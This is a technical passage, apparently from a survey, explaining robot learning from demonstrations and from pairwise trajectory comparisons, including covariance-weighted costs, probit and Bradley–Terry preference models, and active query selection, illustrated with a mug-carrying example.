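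The results are qualitative. Calinon and colleagues report that for small changes in the object's position, the robot "reproduced the important qualitative features of each task". They show example paths and maps of how H changes as the object moves, but they don't give a success rate, compare the method with another, or test it with inexperienced users. A low H only means that the robot stayed close to the demonstrations, so the maps can't replace a success rate. In the mug example, a robot could have a fairly low H and still close its fingers next to the handle.

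### Is H a reward function?

Calinon and colleagues describe H as a cost function for the task. *Statistical learning by imitation of competing constraints* (Calinon and Billard, 2009) describes such a metric as a way of "expressing quantitatively the user's intentions". These descriptions make H sound like a reward function with the sign reversed.

H is a tracking cost that changes with time. It compares the robot's position at each moment with the average path at that moment, so the same posture can be right at step 40 and wrong at step 60. The robot minimises H one step at a time, without considering whether a slightly worse position now would make the next step easier. H isn't the reward of an MDP, because the method has no transition probabilities and no return. After the demonstrations, the user can no longer change the weights.

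Some of these differences are superficial. For example, adding the time step to the state would let an MDP's reward change over time. The more important difference is that the robot gets its weights by measuring how much each description varied and inverting the result, rather than by looking for a cost that would explain why the user moved as they did.

With only one description, the two approaches can give the same result. Suppose the user chooses positions with probability proportional to exp(−H/2), which is the Boltzmann model with a quadratic cost. The positions then have covariance W⁻¹, so inverting the observed covariance recovers the right weights. Levine and Koltun's method gave the same answer in the clearance example, where it fitted a steepness of 1 divided by the variance.

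When descriptions overlap, the weights in H can differ from those in the cost behind the user's behaviour. In the mug demonstrations, the user's hand went to the mug wherever it stood, with no pull towards the 10 cm mark. A learner that inferred that cost would give the hand's position in the room a weight of zero. H gives it a weight of 0.25 because the mug didn't move far between demonstrations. The error is only about a millimetre for mugs within the demonstrated range, because the robot hardly has to generalise there.

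A reward for grasping the mug would also let the robot find a better approach than the user's. H doesn't allow this, because it reaches its lowest possible value, zero, when the robot copies the average path exactly.

### How later work connected the metric to optimal control

Calinon, Bruno and Caldwell (2014), in *A Task-Parameterized Probabilistic Model with Minimal Intervention Control*, kept the inverse covariance as a weight but put it into a cost that the robot adds up over the whole movement:

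C = Σₜ [(x̂ₜ − xₜ)ᵀ Σ̂ₜ⁻¹ (x̂ₜ − xₜ) + uₜᵀ R uₜ].

The control uₜ is the robot's acceleration, and R sets how strongly the cost penalizes it. Because the cost is quadratic and the assumed dynamics are linear, the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method, finds the best controls by working backwards from the end of the movement. The robot can therefore adjust its motion ahead of moments that need precision. If the state includes position, velocity and the time step, −C is the return of a deterministic MDP.

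The controller corrects errors more strongly where the demonstrations varied less. As a simplified case, suppose something knocks the hand 1 cm off its path, u is how far the robot moves it back, and R is 1. Where the demonstrations had a variance of 0.25, the weight is 4 and the robot corrects 80% of the error. Where the variance was 4, the weight is 0.25 and the robot corrects 20%.

*A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval* (Calinon, 2016) shows the same behaviour in a Baxter robot that learned to hold a cup level in one hand and a sugar cube above it in the other. When a person pushed the robot, it gave way as long as the push didn't interfere with either task.

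The tutorial fairly calls this approach a "rudimentary form" of inverse optimal control. The cost function has the right form, and its weights come from demonstrations. But the experimenter still chooses R, so the robot doesn't learn how much effort the user thinks precision is worth. In the simplified case, raising R from 1 to 4 would reduce the larger correction from 80% to 50% with the same demonstrations.

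The more usual approach assumes that the user's behaviour is optimal. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) uses noisy measurements of an expert's optimal trajectories to estimate the quadratic cost that the expert was minimising. An expert who starts from different places will follow different paths, so variation between demonstrations doesn't necessarily mean that the user was indifferent.

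### The covariance formula

Since the weights are inverse covariances, an error in the covariance changes what the robot treats as important. The 2007 formula does appear to contain one. For a single coordinate, let hₖ be the share that Gaussian k has in the blend, with the shares adding up to 1. Calinon and colleagues compute the variance as

Σ hₖ² vₖ.

The appendix to Calinon's tutorial derives a formula that is equivalent to

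Σ hₖ vₖ + Σ hₖ (mₖ − m)²,

where m is the blended position. The 2007 version squares the shares and leaves out the spread between the Gaussians' predictions. Squaring would be correct for a weighted sum of independent quantities. In a mixture, however, each data point comes from one Gaussian or another, so the tutorial's formula is the right one.

The two formulas agree when a single Gaussian dominates, so the error appears mainly during transitions between Gaussians. Suppose two Gaussians have equal shares and variances of 1, and predict positions of 9 and 11. The correct variance is 2, but the 2007 formula gives 0.5, so the robot would give this moment four times the importance it should. Each description has its own mixture, with transitions at different times, so the errors won't generally cancel out.

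The shares in the 2007 paper also leave out how much of the data each Gaussian accounts for, which can shift the points where one Gaussian takes over from another. Calinon and Billard corrected this in 2009 but still squared the shares when averaging the covariances, as did Calinon and colleagues in 2014. An earlier conference paper by Calinon, Guenter and Billard, *On Learning the Statistical Representation of a Task*, had averaged the covariances without squaring the shares.

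The mistake probably had little effect on the three tasks. In the mug example, an even handover that halved the larger variance from 4 to 2 would move the hand from 17.5 cm to 17.1 cm. The central idea doesn't depend on the mistake either, since the weights can be computed with the tutorial's formula instead.

### What the user has to do

Although the method has no explicit user model, it makes the strong assumption that users not only perform the task well but also vary everything that doesn't matter and keep everything else the same. Calinon and colleagues write that an expert teacher explores as much as possible of the variation that the task allows, while a naive user may repeat the task the same way every time.

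The mug example shows what happens when they don't. The hand should go to 18 cm in each case below. The careless user's variance relative to the room is larger because it includes both the mug's movement and the hand's wobble.

| User's demonstrations | Variance in the room | Variance relative to the mug | Hand goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the mug, grasps precisely | 4 | 0.25 | 17.5 cm |
| Never moves the mug, grasps precisely | 0.25 | 0.25 | 14.0 cm |
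| Moves the mug, grasps carelessly | 7.75 | 4 | 15.3 cm |
| Moves the mug, always grasps 2 cm short | 4 | 0.25 | 15.5 cm |

The user who never moves the mug gets the worst result, even though every grasp is perfect. The demonstrations don't show whether the hand should be at the mug or at a certain point on the table, so the robot moves it halfway between them. When the careless user's hand wobbles, the robot treats the wobble as acceptable variation and gives less weight to the mug's position. When a user always grasps 2 cm short, the robot infers that the hand should stop there. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help in any of these cases.

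This method assumes that variation between demonstrations is informative, whereas the Boltzmann model attributes it to the user's random errors. The robot does the same calculation whether the user varied a movement deliberately or by accident, so it can't distinguish variation that an expert allowed from a beginner's unsteadiness.

In *What is the Teacher's Role in Robot Programming by Demonstration?*, Calinon and Billard (2007) suggest that the teacher should watch the robot's progress and adapt. They taught a HOAP-3 humanoid to place a cylinder on a cube, and had it attempt the task in two new arrangements after each demonstration. After one demonstration, it moved in much the same way in both. After three, it could grasp the cylinder but still had difficulty placing it on the cube. The teacher noticed this and began to vary the cube's starting position more. After six demonstrations,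 the robot succeeded in both arrangements.

That is encouraging, but the teacher had to work out that the robot needed more variation in the cube's position, not just more practice. Someone who only wants a robot to move their coffee is unlikely to think of this.

In another experiment from the same paper, the teacher physically adjusted the robot's shoulders and elbows while it tried to lift a large foam die with both hands. The robot knocked the die over on its first attempt, lifted it awkwardly on its third and succeeded on its sixth. The teacher's adjustments resemble corrections, but the robot added each adjusted movement to its model as another demonstration. It could not record that the new movement was better than its previous attempt, or that the new movement might still be far from what the teacher wanted.

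## What did Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learn from comparisons?

Wilson and colleagues built their method around comparisons, whereas the teacher in Calinon and Billard's experiment had no way to tell the robot that its latest attempt was better than the one before. The learner shows the user, whom Wilson and colleagues call the expert, two short trajectories, and the expert picks the one closer to the behaviour they have in mind. From a series of these answers, the learner infers the expert's target policy without trying to estimate the MDP's rewards, which Wilson and colleagues used only to grade the learned policies.

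### Trajectory preference queries

A trajectory preference query consists of two segments of K steps that start in the same state, where K is normally much smaller than the length of the whole task. A query about the mug might start with the arm just short of the laptop and show the next ten steps under two different policies, so the expert doesn't have to watch either policy finish the task. An earlier method by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag needed longer trajectories because its experts had to judge how often a policy visited different parts of the state space.

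The shared start makes the answers easier to interpret. If one segment began with the mug already past the laptop, the expert might prefer it for that reason alone. Wirth and colleagues point out that a preference between segments with different starts could reflect either the starting situation or the policy. They knew of no algorithm that could deal with this in practice, although Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used segments with different starts to fit a reward function.

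### A model of the expert's answers

To learn from an answer, the learner needs a user model. Wilson and colleagues start by measuring how far apart two segments ξ and ξ′ are:

f(ξ, ξ′) = Σₜ (‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖).

At each time step, this adds the distance between the two states to the distance between the two actions. The target policy may be random, so it can produce many different segments from the same start. The distance between a segment and the target policy is therefore an average:

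d(ξ, θ*) = E[f(ξ, ξ*)],

where ξ* is a random segment that the target policy produces from the start of ξ. The symbol θ* stands for the target policy's parameters (not for reward weights, as in inverse reinforcement learning).

The expert prefers the segment with the smaller distance, but can make mistakes. In the model, the expert works out the gap d(ξ₂, θ*) − d(ξ₁, θ*) and chooses ξ₁ if the gap is larger than a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing ξ₁ is then

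P(ξ₁ preferred) = Φ((d(ξ₂, θ*) − d(ξ₁, θ*)) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Statisticians call this a probit model.

Suppose the first segment is at distance 2 from the target policy, the second is at distance 3, and σ is 1. The gap is 1, and Φ(1) = 0.84, so the expert picks the first segment 84% of the time. With σ = 2, the figure falls to 69%. With σ = 1 and a gap of 3, it rises to 99.9%, compared with 95% for the Boltzmann model at β = 1. In both models, the expert makes most mistakes when the gap is small, but in the probit model the expert almost never makes one when the gap is large.

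Only the gap between the distances matters, so distances of 20 and 21 also give 84%. That seems doubtful for people, who may find it harder to say which of two terrible attempts is less terrible.

The distance function causes bigger problems because it adds quantities with different units. Suppose one segment runs 5 cm to the side of the target path, while the other stays on the path but tilts the mug 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) too far. In metres and radians, the distances for one time step are 0.05 and 0.2, so the model predicts that the expert will usually prefer the first segment. With position in centimetres, they are 5 and 0.2, and the prediction reverses. Whoever chooses the scales therefore decides how much tilt matters compared with position, which is the sort of thing the robot was supposed to learn from the user.

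Wirth and colleagues similarly argue that defining a meaningful distance takes a lot of domain knowledge, and that the Euclidean distance Wilson and colleagues used is hard to apply when the state has many continuous dimensions. This distance also compares the segments step by step, without the kind of time warping that Calinon and colleagues applied to their recordings. If the hand moves 1 cm per step, a path that copies the target perfectly but runs two steps late is 2 cm off at every step.

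### From answers to a belief about the target policy

In the experiments, a policy scores each action and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s, θ) = exp(φ(s) · θₐ) / Σ_b exp(φ(s) · θ_b).

Each action a has its own list of weights θₐ, with one weight for each feature of the state. Before the expert answers any questions, the learner assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which makes very large weights unlikely. Adding the same list of numbers to every action's weights leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged, so the expert's answers can't distinguish the two versions, and only this prior makes one more likely than the other.

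Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the answers D:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × Π Φ(z)^y (1 − Φ(z))^(1−y).

The product runs over the queries. For each query, z is the gap in distance divided by σ, calculated as if θ were the target, and y is 1 if the expert chose the first segment and 0 otherwise. A policy becomes more probable when an expert with that policy as the target would have been likely to give the answers the learner received.

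Suppose the target is one of the three routes for the mug and the learner assigns them equal probability. Let the distance f be 1 between the straight and near routes, 2 between near and wide, and 3 between straight and wide, and let σ = 1. The expert first chooses the near route over the wide one, then the near route over the straight one.

| Possible target | Before any answer | After near beats wide | After near beats straight |
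|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 33.3% | 49.4% | 15.6% |
| Near | 33.3% | 49.4% | 82.5% |
| Wide | 33.3% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

The first answer almost rules out the wide route but doesn't separate the other two, because someone who wanted the straight route would also find the near one closer than the wide one. The second answer separates them. It also makes the wide route slightly more probable, since someone who wanted it would usually have given the same answer. The learner never rules out a route completely, so later answers can still make up for a mistaken one.

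### Sampling policies, and why the method needs a simulator

A real policy has a dozen or more continuous parameters, so the learner can't list every possible policy in a table. Instead, it draws a sample of policies from the posterior using a standard algorithm called Hybrid Monte Carlo. The algorithm works like a ball rolling over a landscape of parameter values, with the most probable policies in the valleys. The ball starts at the current policy, gets a push in a random direction and rolls for a while. Its stopping point is the candidate for the next sample. The slope steers the ball towards probable policies, while its momentum helps carry it over ridges into other valleys.

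To find the slope, the learner has to know how the distance d changes with the policy's parameters:

∂d(ξ, θ)/∂θ = E[f(ξ, ξ*) Σₖ ∂ log π(aₖ | sₖ, θ)/∂θ],

where the sum runs over the steps of ξ*. In other words, if simulated segments that contain some action tend to end up far from ξ, making that action more likely increases the distance. (The paper prints this formula with an extra minus sign. This is probably a typing error, since the learner went on to find the target policy in all four experiments.)

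The transition probabilities don't appear inside the sum because the policy's parameters don't affect them. The learner therefore doesn't need a formula for them, but it needs a simulator that can start in any query's initial state, run any policy for K steps and return the result. With 50 answered queries, 20 slope calculations per sample and 10 simulated segments per query in each calculation, a single sample would take 10,000 simulated segments.

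The queries also need a simulator, or at least a way to start both segments from the same state. Before a real robot could show the second segment, somebody would have to return the arm, the mug and the laptop to their exact starting positions, and refill the mug if it had spilled. Christiano and colleagues avoided this requirement because their simulated robots and video games had so many possible states that the system could usually never reach one chosen at random. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also list the shared start as a limitation of the 2012 method, because some environments don't allow it.

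The formula for the posterior doesn't require both segments to start in the same state. Each distance compares a segment with what the target policy would have done from that segment's own starting state, so the learner could calculate the difference between the distances even if the starts differed. The expert would have the harder task, because they would have to ignore that one segment started in a better position.

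When the learner has to commit to a policy, it takes the most probable one in its sample.

### Choosing the next query

Asking the expert to compare segments from two random policies would often waste the expert's time, so Wilson and colleagues propose two ways to choose better questions. Both draw starting states from a distribution that the designer supplies, which can leave out hopeless situations, such as a bicycle that has already crashed.

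In query by disagreement, the learner draws a starting state, samples two policies from the posterior, and simulates both to see how far apart their segments are on average. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it shows the expert one segment from each policy. Otherwise it tries again with a new state. After a set number of failures, it uses the pair that disagreed most.

Wilson and colleagues set the threshold at 1.64σ, where Φ reaches 0.95. If one of the two policies were the target and neither behaved randomly, the expert would pick the right segment at least 95% of the time. The questions are therefore easy to answer, which matters because people make more mistakes when two movements look almost the same.

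The other strategy, expected belief change, looks at the possible answers before asking. The learner generates a set of candidate queries. For each possible answer to a query, it estimates how much the posterior would change:

V = ∫ |P(θ | D) − P(θ | D, answer)| dθ.

It then averages the two values of V, weighted by the estimated probability of each answer, and selects the query with the highest average. This gives better queries, but the calculation takes about ten times as long as query by disagreement.

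The three mug routes show how the strategies differ. At the start, the expected belief change is 0.85 for near against wide, 0.82 for straight against wide and 0.61 for straight against near, so the learner asks about near and wide. After the expert chooses the near route, the expected change from repeating that question is only 0.04. For straight against near it is now 0.68, so the learner asks about that pair next. The table shows these two queries.

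Query by disagreement could start with the same question, but it would have trouble with the second one. The straight and near routes are only 1 apart, which is below the threshold of 1.64. The learner would keep drawing new pairs, about 2% of which would include the nearly eliminated wide route. If it drew one of those, it would ask a question whose answer it could already guess. It would ask about straight and near only after running out of attempts.

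### The four experiments

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four standard simulated control problems. In acrobot, a two-link robot hanging from a fixed point has to swing up into a handstand, using a motor only at its middle joint. In mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In cart-pole, a cart has to keep a pole upright without straying too far, and in the bicycle task, the rider has to stay balanced for 30,000 time steps.

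| Task | Policy parameters | Segment length K | Effect of choosing queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 | 10 | Slight: 25 random queries were enough |
| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | Large: 50 chosen queries matched more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 10 or 20 | Large |
| Bicycle | 100 | 300 | Slight |

The number of parameters is the number of state features multiplied by the number of actions. In mountain car, for example, the policy had eight features and two actions.

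The learner found the target policy in all four tasks, even with random queries. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement in every task except the bicycle task. It also produced the 50 chosen queries in mountain car.

Random queries did badly in mountain car and cart-pole because large regions of the parameter space produce almost identical behaviour. Two policies drawn from the prior often came from the same region, so the expert saw two segments that were hard to tell apart. Later random queries also tended to resemble earlier ones.

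Random queries worked so quickly in acrobot that they left little room for improvement. In the bicycle task, most positions lead to a fall that no policy can stop, so good and bad policies look much the same. Wilson and colleagues therefore started every query close to balance. From there, good and bad policies were easy to tell apart, and good policies weren't rare, so random queries did well too.

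The long segments probably also made the simulated expert in the bicycle task more reliable, because the model adds up distances over time while σ stays at 1. If one segment is closer to the target by 0.1 per step, the gap is about 1 after 10 steps, which gives an 84% chance of a correct answer. After 300 steps the gap is about 30, and the chance of a mistake is practically zero. Longer clips don't make real people infallible, and may even cause them to lose track.

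The paper's text and the caption under its graphs disagree on two details. The text describes the results as averages over 20 runs, but the caption gives 50. The text also sets the segment length, K, to 10 for every task except the bicycle, while the caption gives 20 for cart-pole. Neither discrepancy is likely to change which strategy performed best, but anyone repeating the cart-pole experiment would have to guess K.

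A person can manage fifty queries. The number is also in line with later work on similar problems, where Wirth and colleagues put the typical requirement at 5 to 40 preferences.

### The expert was a program

The expert in these experiments was a program, not a person. It measured the distance from each segment to a target policy and gave a noisy answer using the same rule that the learner assumed. Wilson and colleagues had designed the target policies by hand to perform almost optimally.

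The results are therefore good evidence that the learner can recover a policy when the user model is correct, and that well-chosen queries can greatly reduce the number of answers it needs. They provide no evidence that people compare movements this way. Christiano and colleagues make the same point and add that it isn't clear whether the method would work with real human feedback or on complex tasks.

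Some evidence suggests that it matters whether comparisons come from people or a program. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trained several learners on comparisons from people and again on comparisons from a program that always chose the segment with the higher reward. One learner did much worse with the program, while two others did about the same with both. An and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of feedback as interchangeable. Their program followed a different rule from Wilson's, so the result doesn't show whether the 2012 experiments would have gone better or worse with people.

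The near-optimal targets also kept the experiments from revealing a limitation. The model allows for mistakes in the expert's answers, but not in the target itself. Suppose the user imagines the near route with a slightly jerky turn, because that is how they would do it by hand. If the robot shows them a smoother turn, the model predicts that they will usually reject it in favour of a segment closer to the jerky one. Even with unlimited answers, the learner can at best reproduce the target policy, which loses almost no performance when the target is near-optimal.

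### A policy, a preference model or a utility function?

Wirth and colleagues sort preference-based methods by what they estimate from the user's answers.

Some methods look for the policy that best agrees with the user's answers, without first building a separate model of what the user likes. Others learn a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the user would prefer in a given state. For instance, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a classifier for each pair of actions. In each state, every classifier picks one action of its pair, and the robot takes the action picked most often. The remaining methods learn a utility function, which gives a number to a trajectory or to each step of it, and then search for a policy that makes this number large. Jain and colleagues' score function is a utility function, and so is a reward function fitted to comparisons.

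The survey places the 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues among those that learn a policy, together with a method by Busa-Fekete and colleagues. Busa-Fekete's method keeps a set of policies, asks the user to compare their trajectories and ranks the policies by how often they win. It doesn't need a distance function, but each answer counts only for the two policies compared, so it needs a great many answers. In Wilson's method, every answer affects the probability of every policy, because the learner can calculate how likely the answer would have been under each one.

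A learner with a utility function can evaluate a new trajectory without asking the user again. If the function gives a reward for each step, the robot can also replan when its movements change, for instance because the mug is heavier. A robot with only a learned policy would still send the motor commands that suited the lighter mug.

Christiano and colleagues instead describe the 2012 method as assuming that the reward function is the distance to an unknown target policy. This description has some merit, because the distance d is a sum over time steps, and its negative could therefore serve as a return if the state also included the time and the starting position. The expert would then prefer the segment with the higher return, as in methods that fit a reward.

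But Wilson's learner never plans with this "reward", and doing so would sometimes be a bad idea. Suppose the target policy passes the laptop 10 cm to the left half of the time and 10 cm to the right the other half. At the moment of passing, a segment on the left is an average of 10 cm from the target, because it matches half of the target's segments and is 20 cm from the rest. The same is true of a segment on the right. A segment that goes straight over the laptop also has an average distance of 10 cm, because it is 10 cm from both sides. A planner that minimised the distance would therefore have no reason to keep the coffee away from the laptop. Running the inferred policy avoids this problem, because the policy goes left or right but never over the laptop.

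The same example shows a weakness in the user model, which predicts that the expert will be indifferent between going around the laptop and going over it. A real user would surely object to going over it, and the learner would have to find some other explanation for the answer.

For these reasons, the survey's classification is the better one. The distance to the target policy explains the expert's answers, but the target policy is what the learner estimates and what the robot uses. (Anyone who wants to calculate with the response model should take the formula from the 2012 paper. The survey prints the two distances in the opposite order and divides by an extra √2. In the example with distances of 2 and 3, its version gives the closer segment a 24% chance of winning instead of 84%.)

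### Later methods that learn a policy directly

An and colleagues kept the idea that a good policy should be closer to the segment that the user preferred, but they changed the distance so that the learner no longer needs a simulator. Their distance between a policy π and a segment ξ is

d(π, ξ) = average over t of E‖ã − aₜ‖, with ã drawn from π(· | sₜ).

At every state in the recorded segment, the learner compares the action the policy would take with the recorded action. It does not need to work out which state the policy would have reached next, so the two segments can start in different states, and the learner can use old recordings.

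They also dealt with the fact that distances of 2 and 3 count the same as 20 and 21. If d₁ is the distance to the preferred segment and d₂ the distance to the other one, the policy's score is

log [exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−λd₂))].

With λ = 1, both pairs of distances score −0.3. With λ = 0.5, the first pair scores −1.0 and the second −9.5, so a policy can't get a good score by being far from both segments.

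This method did well in a test that was never run on Wilson's. An and colleagues used between 100 and 500 comparisons from people for each task, together with a large set of recorded movements that nobody had compared. They first trained a network to predict the comparisons and used it to label more pairs. On simulated walking and running tasks, the resulting policies averaged 78.8 on a normalised performance scale, against 67.8 for the better of two methods that fitted a reward to the same comparisons. On tasks where a simulated hand had to handle a pen, the averages were 75.7 and 48.0. The size of this second gap is uncertain because the better reward-fitting method's results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 and 32 points on the two versions of the task.

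Wilson and colleagues modeled mistakes in people's answers, but An and colleagues concede that their method doesn't. Combining a probit or similar error model with the newer distance seems like an obvious next step.

Assmus and colleagues also train a policy without fitting a reward function, but they assume that the evaluators judge by reward. The learner shows the same two segments to several evaluators. If 80% of them prefer the first, it infers that the first segment's return is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and makes the actions in that segment more likely in proportion to this difference. The segments can start in different states, and the transitions can be random. The method was tested on simulated robot control and on fine-tuning a language model. In most of the settings tested, it outperformed three other algorithms that don't use a reward model, and its advantage was larger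 on longer tasks.

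## How is a reward function fitted to comparisons of trajectories?

Assmus and colleagues use people's comparisons only to adjust a policy, but a learner can instead use them to estimate the reward function. Most methods that do this rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Let R(A) and R(B) be the returns of two trajectories. The probability that the user prefers A is

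P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. This is the Boltzmann model with only two options, and the size of the reward absorbs β. If A's return is higher by 2, the user prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

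Suppose the reward is linear, with weights θ. For each comparison i, let dᵢ be the feature totals of the chosen trajectory minus those of the rejected one. The learner looks for the weights that maximise the log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(θ · dᵢ),

whose gradient is

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ (1 − σ(θ · dᵢ)) dᵢ.

Each answer moves the weights towards the features of the chosen trajectory, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. When the returns differ by 2, that probability is 0.12 if the user chooses the trajectory with the higher return. It is 0.88 if the user chooses the other trajectory, which moves the weights in the opposite direction. With a linear reward, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent leads to the best fit.

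In the mug example, suppose the robot already knows that the penalty for a centimetre of travel is *a* = 0.1 and only has to learn *b*, the penalty for a time step near the laptop. The near route is 18 cm longer than the straight one but spends three fewer time steps near the laptop, so its return is higher by 3*b* − 1.8. The user has compared these routes 25 times and picked the near one 22 times (88%). The best fit sets the difference in return to log(22/3) ≈ 1.99, which gives *b* ≈ 1.26. If the user picks the near route again, *b* rises to 1.28. If they pick the straight route, *b* falls to 1.17, a change more than six times as large.

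Surprising answers can have too much influence. If the returns differ by 6, the model expects a mistake only once in about 400 answers, so a user who presses the wrong button pulls the weights with almost full strength. Christiano and colleagues argue that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They therefore assume that the user answers at random 10% of the time:

P(A preferred) = 0.9 σ(R(A) − R(B)) + 0.05.

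This change removes most of the effect of absurd answers on the fit but keeps much of the effect of plausible ones. The pull of a surprising answer falls from nearly 1 to 0.04 when the returns differ by 6, but only from 0.88 to 0.60 when they differ by 2.

### From ranked policies to neural networks

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a candidate policy, which an expert ranked against earlier ones. The robot used the rankings to estimate a return for policies, used that estimate to build a new candidate, and repeated the process. The researchers tested this method on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

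Their next method, *APRIL* (2012), also chose which policy to demonstrate. It learned a utility that was linear in hand-coded features of whole trajectories. The expert compared each new trajectory with the best one so far, which halved the work because they had already seen the best one. The method did not account for mistaken answers.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, added a model of mistakes. Their expert is always right when the difference in utility, z, is larger than some threshold δ. Below the threshold, the probability of a correct answer falls in a straight line, reaching one half at z = 0. The robot doesn't know δ, so it assumes a new value between 0 and M for each answer. Averaging over these values gives

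P(correct) = ½ + (z/2M)(1 + log(M/z)) for z below M.

With M = 1, the expert is right 92% of the time when z = 0.5 and 67% of the time when z = 0.1. Because δ can change between answers, one unusually bad mistake doesn't stop the robot from finding a utility that fits the other answers. However, unlike Christiano's user, the expert in this model never makes a mistake when z is above M.

In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues published a method that ranks actions without estimating a reward. In 2016, Wirth and colleagues combined reward estimation from comparisons with model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a model of the transitions. They assumed that the user tends to choose the trajectory with the higher return. Sadigh and colleagues made the same assumption in 2017 when they learned the weights of a linear reward, but they had the robot generate each pair of trajectories so that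 the user's answer would be informative.

Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-coded features with a neural network that assigns a reward to each observation and action. The network learns from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the predicted rewards. The policy then produces new clips to compare. Users can choose the better clip, call the two equally good, which counts as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them. Short clips are quick to judge, so the researchers needed less than ten times as much human time as Akrour and colleagues to collect about a hundred times as many comparisons.

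On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher reward. On one task human comparisons were better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the tasks.

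A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although nobody had written a reward for backflips.

People had to keep comparing trajectories throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward network had been trained only on comparisons of the agent's clumsy early play, so its predictions were unreliable for the situations that a better player reached.

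### Which comparison should the robot ask for?

A robot that keeps a belief over the weights can choose the question with the highest expected information. Let p(w) be the probability that a user with weights w gives a particular answer. The expected information in bits is

I = H(average of p(w)) − average of H(p(w)),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the averages run over the robot's belief. H is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certain answer. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the user's weights. The best question is therefore one that the robot can't predict but the user can answer confidently.

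Suppose *a* is again 0.1 and the robot considers three values of *b* equally likely. A user with *b* = 0.3 likes the straight route best, one with *b* = 1.2 likes the near route, and one with *b* = 3 likes the wide route.

| Question | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 1.2 | *b* = 3 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight or wide? (chance of straight) | 93% | 27% | 0.03% | 0.57 bits |
| Straight or near? (chance of near) | 29% | 86% | 99.9% | 0.37 bits |
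| Near or wide? (chance of near) | 85% | 69% | 27% | 0.19 bits |

The robot should ask about the straight and wide routes. The user's choice between the near and wide routes is about as hard for the robot to predict, but all three users would often waver between those two, so the answer would reveal little.

Sadigh and colleagues used a different criterion, which *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes as the volume removed from the robot's belief. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this criterion can lead the robot to ask useless questions. An unlikely answer removes more volume than a likely one, so the only way to guarantee a large removal is to ask a question whose two answers the robot considers equally likely. Comparing a trajectory with itself meets this condition exactly, but its expected information is zero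 because every possible user would be equally likely to give either answer.

Christiano and colleagues used an approximation that took less computation. They trained three reward networks and asked about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing questions at random.

Information can also be irrelevant to what the robot does. With *a* = 0.1, the near route is best for any *b* between 0.6 and 2. A question that distinguishes *b* = 0.7 from *b* = 1.9 may be very informative, but the robot will take the near route either way. Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a measure of how similar two reward functions are, such as whether they rank trajectories alike. The robot then asks the question whose answer should make the still-plausible reward functions most similar by that measure. Rewards learned this way transferred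 to new settings up to 85% better than rewards learned using information gain. Akrour and colleagues had also focused on behaviour, by choosing the pair of trajectories from which the user's choice would have the highest expected utility.

A good criterion for choosing pairs helps little if all the available trajectories are alike. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws several sets of weights from the robot's belief, keeps those that differ most, and plans the best trajectory for each. The robot then asks the user to compare the most informative pair. It also searches for a scene that makes the answer more informative. For instance, it may move the laptop in simulation so that a user who cares about it would clearly want a different route from one who doesn't.

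### Using demonstrations as a starting belief

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studies comparisons both as a replacement for demonstrations and as an addition to them. Combining the two is straightforward in principle, because the belief after the demonstrations becomes the starting belief for the comparisons:

P(w | demonstrations, answers) ∝ P(w) × P(demonstrations | w) × Π P(answerᵢ | w).

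In the mug example, suppose the user first demonstrates the near route, having chosen among the three routes by the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The probability of *b* = 1.2 rises from 33% to 53%, and the probabilities of the other two values fall to 24% and 23%. Asking the user to compare the straight and wide routes is still best, but the expected information falls from 0.57 to 0.41 bits because the demonstration has already provided some information about *b*.

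Careless demonstrations can make this starting belief misleading. In Merker and colleagues' example, the user is busy keeping the mug level, and the robot may wrongly infer that the user doesn't care about the laptop. It then has to use its first few questions to correct the error.

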